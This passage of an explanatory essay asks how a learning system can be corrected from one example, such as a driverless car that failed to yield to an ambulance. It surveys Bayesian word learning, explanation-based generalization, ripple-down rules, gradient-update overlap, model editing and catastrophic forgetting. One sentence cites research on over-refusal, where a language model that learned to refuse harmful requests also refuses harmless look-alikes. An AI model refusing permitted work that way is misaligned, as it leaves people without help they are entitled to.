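The learner driver from the opening scene doesn't consider 1,024 rules. She knows that ambulances carry people who need help quickly, and it would never occur to her that white paint matters. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, studied how people combine such prior knowledge with a few examples when they learn a new word. In their model, the learner scores each possible meaning h after seeing n examples X:

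$$P(h \mid X) \;\propto\; P(h) \times \left(\frac{1}{\text{size}(h)}\right)^{n}.$$

P(h) is how plausible the meaning was before any examples, and size(h) is how many things it covers. A meaning that doesn't fit all the examples scores zero. Size matters because seeing only Dalmatians would be a strange coincidence if the word applied to all dogs. Suppose dogs are ten times as numerous as Dalmatians, and a learner first considers "dog" 50 times as likely a meaning as "Dalmatian". After one Dalmatian the odds are still 5 to 1 in favour of "dog", but after three they are 20 to 1 in favour of "Dalmatian".

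To test this, Xu and Tenenbaum showed 22 students photographs of objects with made-up names, such as a Dalmatian called a "fep", and asked them to pick out the other feps from 24 pictures. They also tested children aged three and four with toys. In the test reported here, the experimenter named either one toy three times or three toys once each, so that all the children heard the word equally often. The table shows how often people applied the word to the same narrow kind (other Dalmatians), the same everyday kind (other dogs) and the same broad class (other animals).

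| Learners | Examples shown | Narrow kind (%) | Everyday kind (%) | Broad class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | One | 96 | 76 | 9 |
| Adults | Three of the same narrow kind | 95 | 16 | 1 |
| Children | One | 96 | 40 | 17 |
| Children | Three of the same narrow kind | 94 | 6 | 0 |

Adults made a fairly consistent guess from one example, but adding two similar examples changed it sharply. When the three examples were different kinds of dog, adults chose 91% of the other dogs and only 4% of the other animals. But the words were invented, so no guess could be wrong. The experiment shows that people tend to choose the same scope from one example, which is useful when the teacher is also a person. It doesn't show that one example determines the right scope.

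By the same reasoning, three ambulance clips would suggest a rule about ambulances only, while clips of an ambulance, a fire engine and a police car would suggest a rule about emergency vehicles. This reasoning can mislead when the examples are failures, because Xu and Tenenbaum's formula assumes that examples are drawn at random from everything the word covers. If a car already yields to fire engines but not to ambulances, all the clips of its failures will show ambulances, even though the rule it should follow covers both.

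People also rely on assumptions about the teacher. Xu and Tenenbaum describe an experiment in which an adult said "Let's glip the doll", performed one action, said "Oops!", performed another and said "There!" Children understood that "glip" meant the action that followed the "Oops!" They could not have learned this from the pairing of word and action alone. Frank, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2008), in *Using speakers' referential intentions*, built a model that infers what a speaker is trying to communicate while it learns the words, and it predicts learning from a single trial. Similarly, the learner driver assumes that her passenger spoke up because of something that had just changed. It had been raining for an hour, but the siren had only just come within earshot.

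A speaker can also state the contrast directly. In a study that Xu and Tenenbaum describe, an adult asked children for "the chromium tray, not the blue one", and many worked out from one or two such requests that "chromium" meant the olive-green colour of the other tray. Roughly five weeks later, about half still remembered the word. The phrase "not the blue one" works like a near miss because it shows the child that the relevant difference is colour.

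A full sentence can convey more. "Pull over for anything with a siren, unless there's a barrier between you" picks out one rule and also supplies the missing eleventh feature. A learner that could only ask whether yielding was right in individual scenes would need at least ten yes-or-no answers, in the worst case, to single out one of the original 1,024 rules. The sentence is efficient because the speaker and listener both know the word "siren" and already share a good idea of what it covers.

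A strong objection to comparing the learner driver with a machine is that she has already spent years near roads. A fair comparison would count those years against the network's whole training, and then add one example to each. Xu and Tenenbaum's results give this objection some support. After one example, children extended the word to the same everyday kind only 40% of the time, compared with 76% for adults, and the researchers suggest that adults may have learned this habit from long experience with words. The two tests differed, though, because the adults picked from an array of photographs while the children answered questions about one toy at a time.

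The objection is right that the ambulance scene doesn't show that people have a better way of learning from a single example. The scene could equally be explained by people knowing more beforehand. The practical difference remains, because the driver brings that knowledge to the road and a network trained only on recordings of driving may not. The third premise therefore applies to people as well as machines. One example settles the scope only for a learner that already has a way to eliminate most of the rival rules.

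### Deriving the rule from an explanation

In the 1980s, researchers tried to give machines that prior knowledge explicitly. *Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986) describes a method that derives a general rule from one example by proving why the example is correct. The method takes four inputs: the concept to learn, one example of it, a domain theory (a set of rules and facts about the subject), and a requirement that the learned rule use only terms the system can easily check.

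One of their examples is learning when it is safe to stack one object on another. The program is given an example of a red box on a blue end table, with the box's volume and density and the owners of both objects. Its theory includes the rules that an object is safe to stack on a heavier one, that weight is volume times density, and that an end table weighs 5 units unless there is other information. From these the program proves that the box is safe on the table. It then works backwards through the proof to find the most general conditions under which every step still holds. The resulting rule is that any object whose volume times density is below 5 is safe on any end table. The rule doesn't mention colour or ownership because the proof never used them.

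For the ambulance, the theory might contain four rules:

- A vehicle sounding a siren is on an emergency run.
- A vehicle on an emergency run has priority.
- A car is in the way of any vehicle coming up behind it on the same side of the road.
- A car must pull over if it is in the way of a vehicle that has priority.

The proof that the car should have pulled over uses the siren, the approach from behind and the side of the road, but not the paint, the rain or the green light. The method therefore produces the rule "if a vehicle with a siren comes up behind on the same side of the road, pull over", one of the 1,024. This rule covers fire engines with sirens but excludes tow trucks, as well as ambulances on the far side of a divided road. The method has determined the rule's scope from one clip, and the proof gives a reason for it.

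The rule does not cover the silent fire engine or the oncoming police car. As Mitchell and colleagues explain, the learned rule covers only cases for which the same explanation holds. If the theory also supports the same conclusion through a different explanation, the system needs another example to learn a rule from that explanation.

One could fairly ask whether such a system learns anything, since its theory already implied the rule. Mitchell and colleagues answer that the output must be in a form the system can use, and that without this requirement there would be "nothing to learn". In the ambulance case, the clip shows the system which of the many consequences of its theory is worth working out and storing. This is useful, but it requires someone to have written down the relevant knowledge before the failure.

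That is the method's main drawback. A theory that covers ambulances, officers' gestures and dark traffic lights would be long, and one bad rule in it can produce confident mistakes. If the theory stated that every vehicle with flashing lights was on an emergency run, the car could learn from a single clip, through a valid proof, to pull over for tow trucks. Constructing the proof can also be as hard as proving theorems in general. DeJong and Mooney replied in the journal's next issue with *Explanation-Based Learning*, which described six problems they saw in the framework, including its treatment of what makes a learned rule usable.

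A weaker theory can still help. Mitchell and colleagues discuss a program by Winston and others that learned what a cup looks like without general rules about handles or flat bottoms. It built its explanations from analogies with stored cases, such as a suitcase that can be lifted because it has a handle and a brick that is stable because its bottom is flat. This takes less work than writing a full theory, but the explanations are plausible rather than proven, so the resulting rule may cover too many or too few cases.

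### Attaching an exception to the rule that failed

Ripple-down rules, which Paul Compton and R. Jansen first proposed in 1988, need no theory of the domain. The system starts with very few rules and goes into use. When it gets a case wrong, an expert adds a rule that applies only where the faulty rule has already fired. After two corrections, the car's rules might look like this:

- If the light is green, drive on.
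  - Except if there is a siren: pull over.
    - Except if a barrier separates the two vehicles: drive on.

The ambulance clip led to the siren rule. When the car later stopped needlessly for an ambulance across a divided road, an engineer attached the barrier rule to the siren rule. Neither correction can change what the car does at a green light with no siren, because the system never reaches the exceptions there. *Paul Compton's home page* describes the aim as correcting a system in use without degrading what it already does well or making each new correction harder than the last.

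The method handles scope by asking the expert for a small piece of it at a time. The expert only has to name something that separates the new case from the ones the faulty rule handled correctly, without foreseeing tow trucks or divided roads. This resembles the feature feedback described at the start, in which a teacher points to a difference between two examples. Compton and Jansen had a philosophical reason for the design. As Compton summarizes it in *Ripple Down Rules*, experts can't explain how they reach a conclusion, but they can justify it in a particular context. *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules* likewise notes that experts are usually good at judging cases but bad at stating their knowledge in abstract form. If that is right, the passenger probably couldn't state a complete rule about emergency vehicles.

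Pathology laboratories have used the method on a large scale to add comments to test results for doctors. Compton, Peters and colleagues (2005) report that staff at one laboratory added over 16,000 rules in 29 months, as a minor extension of their normal duties, while the system interpreted six million cases. This is good evidence that people can correct a system one case at a time in routine use, without collecting a new dataset for each error.

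The same figures work out to about one new rule for every 375 cases. Compton and colleagues take the continuing additions as a sign that the laboratory valued the system, and some of the rules covered entirely new areas. But corrections with a narrow scope would also lead to steady additions. A laboratory can accept this because a pathologist who sees a poor comment can change it, but on the road each gap in scope leads to another driving mistake.

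Attaching each exception to one rule can also make engineers add the same exception several times. The siren rule above applies only at green lights. A car waiting at a red light with an ambulance behind it follows a different rule, so engineers have to add the siren exception there too, and again for roundabouts and car parks. They could put the siren rule at the top so that it applied everywhere, but then it could change the car's behaviour in many situations that nobody had checked.

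A laboratory report is also a table of named measurements, so an expert can refer to them directly in a rule. In a car, the siren rule and other hand-written rules depend on trained detectors. Compton describes wrapping ripple-down rules around another system, possibly a machine-learned one, and overriding its answer when a rule applies. The wrapper can correct a wrong decision, but if the detector misses the siren, the siren rule won't apply.

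Somebody must also notice each mistake. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* set out to make such systems recognise when a case is beyond their competence and ask for help, which they don't do by default. In a laboratory, pathologists check reports as part of their job. But a driverless car may have nobody on board, and if it delays an ambulance by ten seconds without a collision, the developer may never learn about the mistake.

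## What a single weight update does to a network

Suppose the developer does find out that the car delayed an ambulance, and an engineer has one correctly labelled clip of the scene. The fourth premise of the case for retraining is that one weight update computed from that clip changes the network too little or too much.

Let f(x) be the network's output for a scene x, treated here as a single number. The engineer trains on another scene x′ by taking one gradient step of size η. If the step is small, the output for x changes by about

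$$\Delta f(x) \approx -\eta\, K(x,x')\, \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f(x')}, \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

The last factor in the first formula is the loss gradient at x′, which is large when the network is badly wrong there. K is the overlap between the two scenes. To compute it, the engineer multiplies the output gradients for the two scenes weight by weight and adds up the results. K is zero if the two outputs depend on different weights, and large if they depend on the same weights in the same way, in which case training on one scene also changes the output for the other.

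The engineer wants a large overlap between the ambulance clip and other scenes where the car should yield, and almost none between the clip and an ordinary green light. Changing the step size can't achieve this, because it scales all the changes by the same factor.

### Two scenes and two weights

In the simplest case, a scene has two features, a green light and a siren, and the network's score is a weighted sum of them. The weights are 2 for green and 0 for siren, and a positive score means "go". The ordinary green light (1, 0) and the ambulance scene (1, 1) both score 2. The engineer sets a target of −2 for the ambulance scene and uses half the squared error as the loss, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the score is the error, which is 4.

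For a weighted sum, the gradient for a scene is the list of its features. The ambulance scene's overlap with itself is therefore 1·1 + 1·1 = 2, and its overlap with the ordinary scene is 1·1 + 1·0 = 1. Training on the ambulance scene therefore always changes the output for the ordinary scene half as much as the output for the ambulance scene.

| Training | Weights (green, siren) | Ordinary scene | Ambulance scene |
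|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| One step of 0.05 on the ambulance | (1.8, −0.2) | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| One step of 0.5 on the ambulance | (0, −2) | 0 | −2 |
| The same, then one step of 0.5 on the ordinary scene | (1, −2) | 1 | −1 |
| Ten such rounds | (1.92, −3.85) | 1.92 | −1.92 |
| Both scenes until the error is zero | (2, −4) | 2 | −2 |

The car still drives on after the small step. The large step makes it yield to the ambulance but also reduces the score for an ordinary green light to zero, so the score no longer favors going.

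The premise isn't strictly true even in this example, because a single update with a step of one third gives the ordinary scene a score of 0.67 and the ambulance scene −0.67, which puts both on the right side of zero. The range of step sizes that work narrows as the scenes become more alike. If they shared 99 features and differed only in the siren, that range would be about 1% wide, and the best achievable scores would be about 0.01 and −0.01. Real scenes have many features in common, so the premise is close to true for a plain update on one clip.

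Training on both scenes works because it leaves the green weight at 2 and changes only the weight of the siren, the one feature that differs between the scenes. Training on the ambulance clip alone can't produce this result, because the clip contains both features and the update changes their weights equally.

Later training can also weaken a correction. After the small step, further training on ordinary green lights moves the green weight back up to 2. This raises the ambulance scene's score from 1.6 to 1.8, undoing half of the correction. If this happens after every ambulance clip, the car needs 14 clips before it yields, compared with seven if the clips come one after another.

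### Overlap in real networks

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) extends this kind of analysis to language models, which output a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) illustrates the formula with handwritten digits. One update on a picture of a 4 also made the network more likely to call a picture of a 9 a "4", but had almost no effect on its answer for a 0. To people, too, a 4 looks more like a 9 than like a 0. An ambulance scene and an ordinary green light are probably also similar enough that an update on one changes a network's answer for the other.

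*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the formula to study over-refusal, in which a language model that has learned to refuse harmful requests also refuses harmless ones that resemble them.

Overlaps change as the weights change, so the formula could become useless after a few steps. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), overlaps stay nearly fixed in very wide networks trained with small steps. For language models, Ren and Sutherland tested a weaker assumption, that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable. Ren found that this also held for digits over most of training. An engineer could therefore measure overlaps before an update to estimate roughly which scenes it will disturb.

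The formula also explains why a network can seem not to learn an exception at first. Ren trained a small network on artificial data in three classes. When an example's label disagreed with those of its neighbours, the network's answer for that example first moved towards the neighbours' label and only later towards its own. Early in training, the errors on all the examples are about equally large, so the neighbours have more influence because there are more of them. As the network learns the neighbours, their errors shrink, and the example's own error then has more influence than theirs.

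An ambulance clip among thousands of ordinary green lights is in the same position. Ren notes that stopping before the turn can keep a network from learning wrong labels, but if the clip's label is correct, the developer has to train past the turn.

Training a model to avoid some answers can also make the desired ones less likely. Ren and Sutherland describe this "squeezing effect" in models trained for too long on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Suppose the car should pull over for the ambulance, but its network gives a probability of 90% to driving on, 9% to pulling over and 1% to stopping in the lane, and engineers penalize stopping in the lane. A gradient step lowers the score of the penalized action and raises the other scores in proportion to their current probabilities. With a step size of 1 applied directly to the scores, driving on rises to 95.6%, and pulling over falls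 to 4.3%, about half its earlier probability.

### How long one exposure lasts

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured what a language model learns from a single exposure to a text. They wrote 120 passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars, and inserted them into the training of OLMo, an open model whose developers had published partly trained versions and the original data. Some passages appeared once and others ten times, 100 training steps apart. Each passage was one of 2,048 text sequences in its step.

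After each exposure, the model gave a clearly higher probability to the right ending of sentences about the passage. The gain was largest for sentences copied from the passage, smaller for paraphrases, and smallest for conclusions that required combining several sentences. It then shrank as training continued on other text. For passages that the model had read ten times, Chang and colleagues found that the share of the gain that remained fell roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of steps since its peak:

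$$R(t_2) - R(t_1) \approx -a\,\log_{10}\frac{t_2}{t_1}.$$

In the 7-billion-weight model, halfway through the pretraining stages they tested, a was about 0.25 for paraphrased questions about a passage the model had read ten times verbatim. Each tenfold increase in steps therefore removed about a quarter of the original gain. By extrapolating the line, they estimated that the gain would disappear after about 95 billion more training tokens. The estimate is rough because they followed the model for only a small part of that training.

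From this they derive what they call a learnability threshold. If a fact comes up again before the gain from the last exposure has faded, the gains accumulate until the model can state the fact. If the interval between exposures is longer, the model may never learn the fact, however long training lasts. This would help explain why accuracy on obscure facts depends so heavily on the number of relevant documents.

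The model gained about as much from each exposure after pretraining on 1.5 trillion tokens as it did after 170 billion, but a model with 7 billion weights gained more than one with 1 billion. When the researchers reduced the number of sequences in each step from 2,048 to 128, each exposure had a larger effect, but the gain was estimated to disappear after about one-thirtieth as many tokens.

Pretraining deliberately gives a single sequence very little influence, so the experiment doesn't show that an update from one example must be weak. An engineer making a correction could use a larger step or repeat the example. Chang and colleagues also measured probabilities without checking what the model wrote, and a large relative gain in probability may leave the output unchanged. An answer that rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 is ten times as likely, but the model will still hardly ever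 give it.

### When a correction spills over

Repeating an example strengthens its effect but can also spread that effect to contexts where it doesn't belong. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, studied this with 1,320 short texts, ranging from plain facts to shuffled words. Each contained one of 12 keywords, such as "vermilion", "Guatemala" or "electrician". They trained a language model on each text in a separate run, usually by including it alongside seven ordinary examples in 20 to 40 consecutive updates. They then asked the model to complete unrelated sentences on the same theme.

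One text described vermilion as the colour most often associated with joy. After training on it, a model completed a sentence about polluted water by describing its colour as often a muddy brown, "but it can also be vermilion". It also used "vermilion" for sand and human skin. Sentences on other themes, such as countries or jobs, were much less affected. An earlier study, *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), found a similar effect with a false statement about how many million years ago mammals appeared. The number in that statement, 79, appeared in answers about how fast mammals run and how far they travel.

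Sun and colleagues could predict before training how much spillover a text would cause, using the probability the model gave to the keyword in that text. When the probability was below about one in 1,000, the text usually caused spillover, while above that it caused very little. The pattern held for models from three families. When they spaced the exposures 20 updates apart, the pattern was already visible after three exposures.

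This makes exceptions harder to correct, because a correction will often be a surprising example, the kind that most affected the network's responses to other inputs. In the driving case, the network would start to produce "pull over" at ordinary green lights.

It isn't clear why surprise matters so much. The loss gradient is not much larger for a keyword with a probability of one in 100,000 than for one with a probability of one in ten, because it depends on how far the current probability is from 1. A model may need to change more in total to learn surprising text. Sun and colleagues tested this idea. In Google's PaLM 2, spillover rose with how well the model learned the text, but in Llama and Gemma it did not. They say that the mechanism "still eludes us".

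They found two ways to reduce the spillover. In the first, they rewrote a text so that intermediate descriptions led up to the surprising word, which spread the surprise over several words. This reduced the median spillover by 75% in PaLM 2 and by about 50% in the other two models. In the second, they computed the update as usual and then discarded the largest 8% of weight changes. This reduced the median spillover in PaLM 2 by 96%, and the model still learned the text and predicted ordinary text as well as before.

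These results are strong evidence that a correction can be effective without doing a lot of damage elsewhere. But Sun and colleagues measured spillover only in places where the keyword didn't belong. Some spillover is desirable, because a car corrected to yield to ambulances should also yield to fire engines. The experiment doesn't show whether either remedy would preserve this kind of spillover.

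### Editing one association

Model editing is an attempt to choose the change to the weights more carefully. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a well-known method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). For example, an engineer might want the model to answer that the Eiffel Tower is in England instead of France.

1. The engineer looks for the internal states that matter most for the answer. A method called causal tracing scrambles the name "Eiffel Tower" in the input, then restores the model's original internal states one at a time to see which of them bring back "France".
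2. The search points to a layer in the middle of the network and to the last token of the name. One part of that layer is a table of weights, W, that turns an input vector into an output vector. ROME treats W as a memory, with the input for "Eiffel Tower" as the key, k.
3. By gradient descent, the program finds an output vector, v, that makes the rest of the model answer "England".
4. It adds a matrix Δ to W so that the key k now produces v. The model's other weights stay as they were.

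Many matrices would satisfy the last step. ROME picks the one that least disturbs the outputs for other keys, using statistics on the keys that occur in a large body of text. If C is the sum of kᵢkᵢᵀ over those recorded keys, the matrix is

$$\Delta = \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}.$$

It has rank one, which means that every row is a multiple of the same vector.

This rule does much better than an ordinary gradient step on the two-weight example. Suppose the engineer has recorded 99 ordinary green lights and one scene with a siren but no green light. The rule then changes the weights from (2, 0) to (1.96, −3.96). The ambulance scene gets its target score of −2, and the ordinary green light still scores 1.96. One corrective example is enough here because the rule uses statistics from the recorded scenes, many of which rely on the green weight and hardly any on the siren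 weight.

The rule puts the change on whatever is unusual about the example, relevant or not. If the scene also contained a purple bus, and purple buses were as rare in the records as sirens, the rule would divide the change equally between the two. The next ambulance without a purple bus would then score almost exactly zero, and so would a purple bus at an ordinary green light. No update rule can determine from one clip how broadly the correction should apply.

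Meng and colleagues tested edits on 7,500 statements with GPT-2 XL and 2,000 with GPT-J, two older language models. After ordinary training on the new statement, GPT-J gave the new answer every time, but it got nearly 90% of prompts about neighbouring subjects wrong. They report that every method they tested except ROME either failed to apply the edit to rephrased questions or also gave the new answer for unrelated subjects. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) later applied ROME to a language model with a different architecture.

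An edit that works at one layer doesn't prove that the fact was stored there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared where causal tracing locates facts with where edits work in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, and reported "surprising differences" between the two. An engineer can still use an edit when nobody fully understands why it works, but its other effects will be harder to predict.

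Editing can also change a classifier's rule. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021) discusses a network that uses wheels to recognize cars and fails when the wheels are wooden. If developers retrain it on cars with wooden wheels, it may still fail on scooters and trucks that have them. The researchers instead edit the network to treat any wooden wheel as it would a standard one. They replace the wheel in a picture with a wooden one, then change one layer so that the wooden wheel produces the features that the standard wheel did.

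This gives a correction a fairly clear scope, because the edit applies to wheels and whatever the network already does with wheels carries over. It suits cases where the network has learned the right response but fails to recognize the object. If a city repainted its ambulances green, engineers could make the network treat a green ambulance like a white one, but this would help only if the network already stopped for white ones.

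### Implied facts and repeated edits

A person who learns that the Eiffel Tower has moved to England will also expect visitors to pay for tickets in pounds. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call such consequences ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They built a test, RippleEdits, and found that the leading editing methods often failed to make the implied changes. Similarly, an edit that made the car's network pull over for a siren might not make it wait until the ambulance had passed.

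According to the first-order formula, an update to one fact should also affect a fact it implies if the gradients of the two overlap. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) examines this by comparing gradient similarity with performance on ripple effects. The overlap need not match what people consider related. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) argues that unwanted side effects come mainly from correlations in a model's internal representations, and that these can differ from human understanding. The muddy water that turned vermilion is a plausible example of such a side effect.

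Standard tests may make editing look worse than it would be in practice. In CounterFact, the dataset Meng and colleagues used, the new answer is always false. A false statement conflicts with much of what the model has learned, so its consequences may be especially hard to teach. When engineers correct a real mistake, the new answer is true, and the model may already have learned many facts that agree with it. On the other hand, short statements with one subject and one answer are easier to edit and check than ordinary text. The spillover test by Sun and colleagues is more realistic in this respect because it uses free-flowing passages.

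RippleEdits tests one edit at a time, but a system with a long tail of exceptions would need many, and their small side effects would add up. If each edit made 0.1% of the still-correct unrelated answers wrong, and nothing repaired them, only about 37% of those answers would remain correct after 1,000 edits. The actual damage could be smaller if the edits affect the same answers, or larger if they interact.

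The two-weight example shows another limit. To leave the score for an ordinary green light unchanged, an engineer can alter only the siren weight, setting it to −4. The scores for the two scenes then determine both weights, so a siren without a green light scores −4, and no edit can change that score without changing one of the other two. In general, a layer with d inputs can meet at most d independent requirements exactly. Layers in large models have thousands of inputs, which leaves room for many edits, but preserving behavior on ordinary text or ordinary driving already takes up much of that capacity.

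Researchers are still working on how an edit affects related facts. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026), for example, optimizes an edit together with its neighbourhood.

### One training problem and many updates

Reinforcement learning offers the strongest evidence that one example can improve a network broadly. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on a single mathematics problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that one well-chosen mathematics problem can produce significant gains in physics, chemistry and biology. A problem the researchers constructed to combine several subjects worked even better, and the method outperformed training on larger datasets.

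This kind of training uses one problem but many updates. For each update, the model attempts the problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and the update makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. A hypothetical run of 1,000 updates with eight attempts each would include 8,000 graded attempts. Because the model writes a different solution each time, it trains on many of its own solutions even though the problem never changes.

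The size of each update depends on how often the model already succeeds. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the program measures each reward against the group's average and divides by the standard deviation, as a common method called GRPO does. If a share α of the attempts succeed, the update is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}.$$

This is largest when half the attempts succeed, and zero when all or none do. *Behavior Injection* (2025) similarly concludes that the effect of one such update on another problem depends mainly on the success rate and on a measure of overlap between the two problems, like K in the first-order formula. A model that never solves the training problem learns nothing from it, because there is no successful attempt for the update to make more likely.

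This is one reason to think the training draws out an ability the model already has. The gains in other subjects are another reason, since a mathematics problem doesn't contain the facts needed to answer a biology question. *One Sample to Rule Them All* describes reinforcement learning as a way for reasoning ability to be "unleashed". Part of the gain could also come from simple habits, such as giving the final answer in the form the checking program expects.

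The opposing view is that training can teach a model to combine steps it knows in ways it would almost never have tried. The subtitle of *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make", suggests a position between the two views. If a long solution depends on a few such decisions, changing them could turn a model that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds.

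Researchers can test the two views by giving the original model many attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem on 10% of attempts has about an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts. If training raises its success rate on the first attempt to 80%, it has become much more reliable at finding a solution it could already produce. It would be better evidence of a new ability if the trained model regularly solved a problem that the original model had failed thousands of times. Even then, the distinction is somewhat arbitrary, because a model that gives an answer with a probability of one in a billion can in some sense already produce it.

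These results show that improving a network doesn't always take a large set of new examples. It may still take another round of training, since the model goes through many updates. The model also becomes broadly better at solving problems, whereas fixing a rare exception means changing the response to one kind of case and leaving similar cases alone. And the researchers chose or constructed the problem for its effect, which nobody did with the ambulance clip.

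A developer could still try the same approach by putting the ambulance clip into a simulator and letting the network attempt the scene thousands of times. This would require a program to score each attempt, and a score that rewarded only getting out of the ambulance's way could teach the car to pull over at every green light. The network would also have to pull over in some early attempts. A vision-language-action model may well do so, but a network trained only on recordings in which drivers go at green lights might never try it.

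## Adding corrections without losing old abilities

Suppose an engineer does get the car to pull over for the ambulance. A month later the fleet fails at a junction where the traffic lights are out, and a month after that it fails when an officer waves traffic through a red light. Learning each new response without losing the earlier ones is called continual learning. It involves a trade-off between changing quickly and staying stable, which *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) calls the stability-plasticity problem. The system's weights must change for it to learn from a new clip, but changing them a lot may erase what it learned from older clips.

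### How quickly a network can forget

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network the 17 sums that include a 1, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and 1 + 9. Once it had learned them thoroughly, they trained it on the sums that include a 2. According to French, correct answers on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within the first five rounds of new training, and to 1% after five more. By the fifteenth round, the network got none of the old sums right.

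French traces this to all the sums sharing one set of weights, which also lets a network generalize. The two-weight car had the same fault on a small scale. The large step that taught it to yield to an ambulance also reduced its score for an ordinary green light to zero.

Some of the old learning can survive even when a network fails every old question. Such networks often relearned the old material quickly, although later work found cases where they did not. Even so, the car would still drive badly until somebody noticed.

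People forget too, though usually more gradually than networks do. In a 1959 experiment, people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (such as "dax" with "regal"), then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. *APECS*, a paper on modelling human memory, puts their recall of the first list at about 50% once they had nearly mastered the second. *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning* found that people learning movements showed signs of catastrophic interference under some conditions but seemed immune under others.

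The order of training matters a lot. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. They returned to 40 seconds no faster than they had switched to 8, as if they had never learned the 40-second interval. Rats that had first learned both intervals mixed together could later switch between them quickly.

### A fast store and a slow learner

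McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed in 1995 that the brain avoids catastrophic forgetting by dividing learning between the hippocampus and the neocortex. The hippocampus quickly stores individual episodes. The neocortex learns slowly, from new episodes interleaved with older ones, so it can learn what many episodes have in common without the latest one overwriting what it learned from the rest.

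*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) summarizes later evidence for two such stages. The brain first stabilizes a new memory during or soon after learning. It then replays recent patterns of activity, including during sleep, which strengthens and reorganizes the memory.

If this is right, the learner driver can remember the passenger's remark at the next siren even though her driving habits have hardly changed. Her brain may also repeat the remark many times, in which case she gets more training from it than "telling a person once" suggests.

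### Rehearsing old examples

The most direct remedy, replay, copies the interleaving. Engineers store old examples and mix some into each batch of new ones, so that training keeps the error low on both. Replay protects the network's answers on the stored examples. In the two-weight car, training on the ambulance and the ordinary green light together gave the right answer for both.

A related method, distillation, preserves the old network's outputs instead of the original labels. *Continual Learning for Robotics* (2019) describes how engineers give both networks the same input and train the new one to match the old one's output. This also generally requires stored data from each earlier task.

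The amount of rehearsal grows with the number of things to remember. If a developer makes 1,000 corrections in sequence and rehearses ten examples of every earlier correction each time, the network rehearses about five million examples in total. Rehearsing a random sample of old driving scenes takes less computation but will usually miss the earlier corrections. If ambulances at green lights make up one scene in 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 scenes has about a 1% chance of including one. Developers who use replay to protect rare exceptions therefore have to store those exceptions separately and rehearse them far more often than they occur.

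### Protecting important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) avoids rehearsal by making some weights harder to change. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, start from the observation that a large network can usually do a task equally well with many different settings of its weights. There is probably a setting that suits the new task and lies close to the old one. To find it, they first estimate how much each weight matters to the old task, then train on the new task while minimizing

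$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2.$$

The first term is the loss on the new task. In the second term, the penalty, θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ with the label "old" is its value after the old task, and λ sets how much the old task counts. Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information, which measures its importance. It roughly equals how sharply the old loss curves upward when that weight moves. The penalty acts like a spring that holds each weight near its old value, and the spring is stiffer for more important weights.

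In the two-weight car, suppose the old data contain only ordinary green lights, so the green weight has an importance of 1 and the siren weight has an importance of 0. Training on the ambulance clip alone with the EWC penalty moves the weights from (2, 0) to (2, −4), which gives the correct scores of 2 for the ordinary green light and −2 for the ambulance scene. If the penalty gave both weights an importance of 1, they would end at (0.67, −1.33), and the scores would be 0.67 and −0.67.

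Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw a similar difference in real networks. They made a series of tasks from handwritten digits by shuffling the pixels in a different fixed way for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the first task. Equal springs protected that task but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. With EWC, it did well on both. The researchers also trained a system on ten Atari games in random order, with a top score of 10 for playing all ten at human level or better. With ordinary training its score stayed below 1, but with EWC it learned several games. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed on digit tasks that EWC greatly reduces forgetting and slightly slows new learning.

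None of these tests involved just one correction. In the Atari experiment, EWC began to protect a game only after the system had played 20 million frames of it, or about 93 hours at 60 frames a second.

EWC can also fail to protect rare exceptions, because Fᵢ is an average over the old data. If one old scene in 10,000 has a siren, the siren weight in the two-weight car gets a spring 10,000 times weaker than the green weight's. A later correction could then move the siren weight almost freely and undo the ambulance fix. To prevent this, an engineer would have to calculate importance separately on the earlier corrections.

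### Changing only a small part

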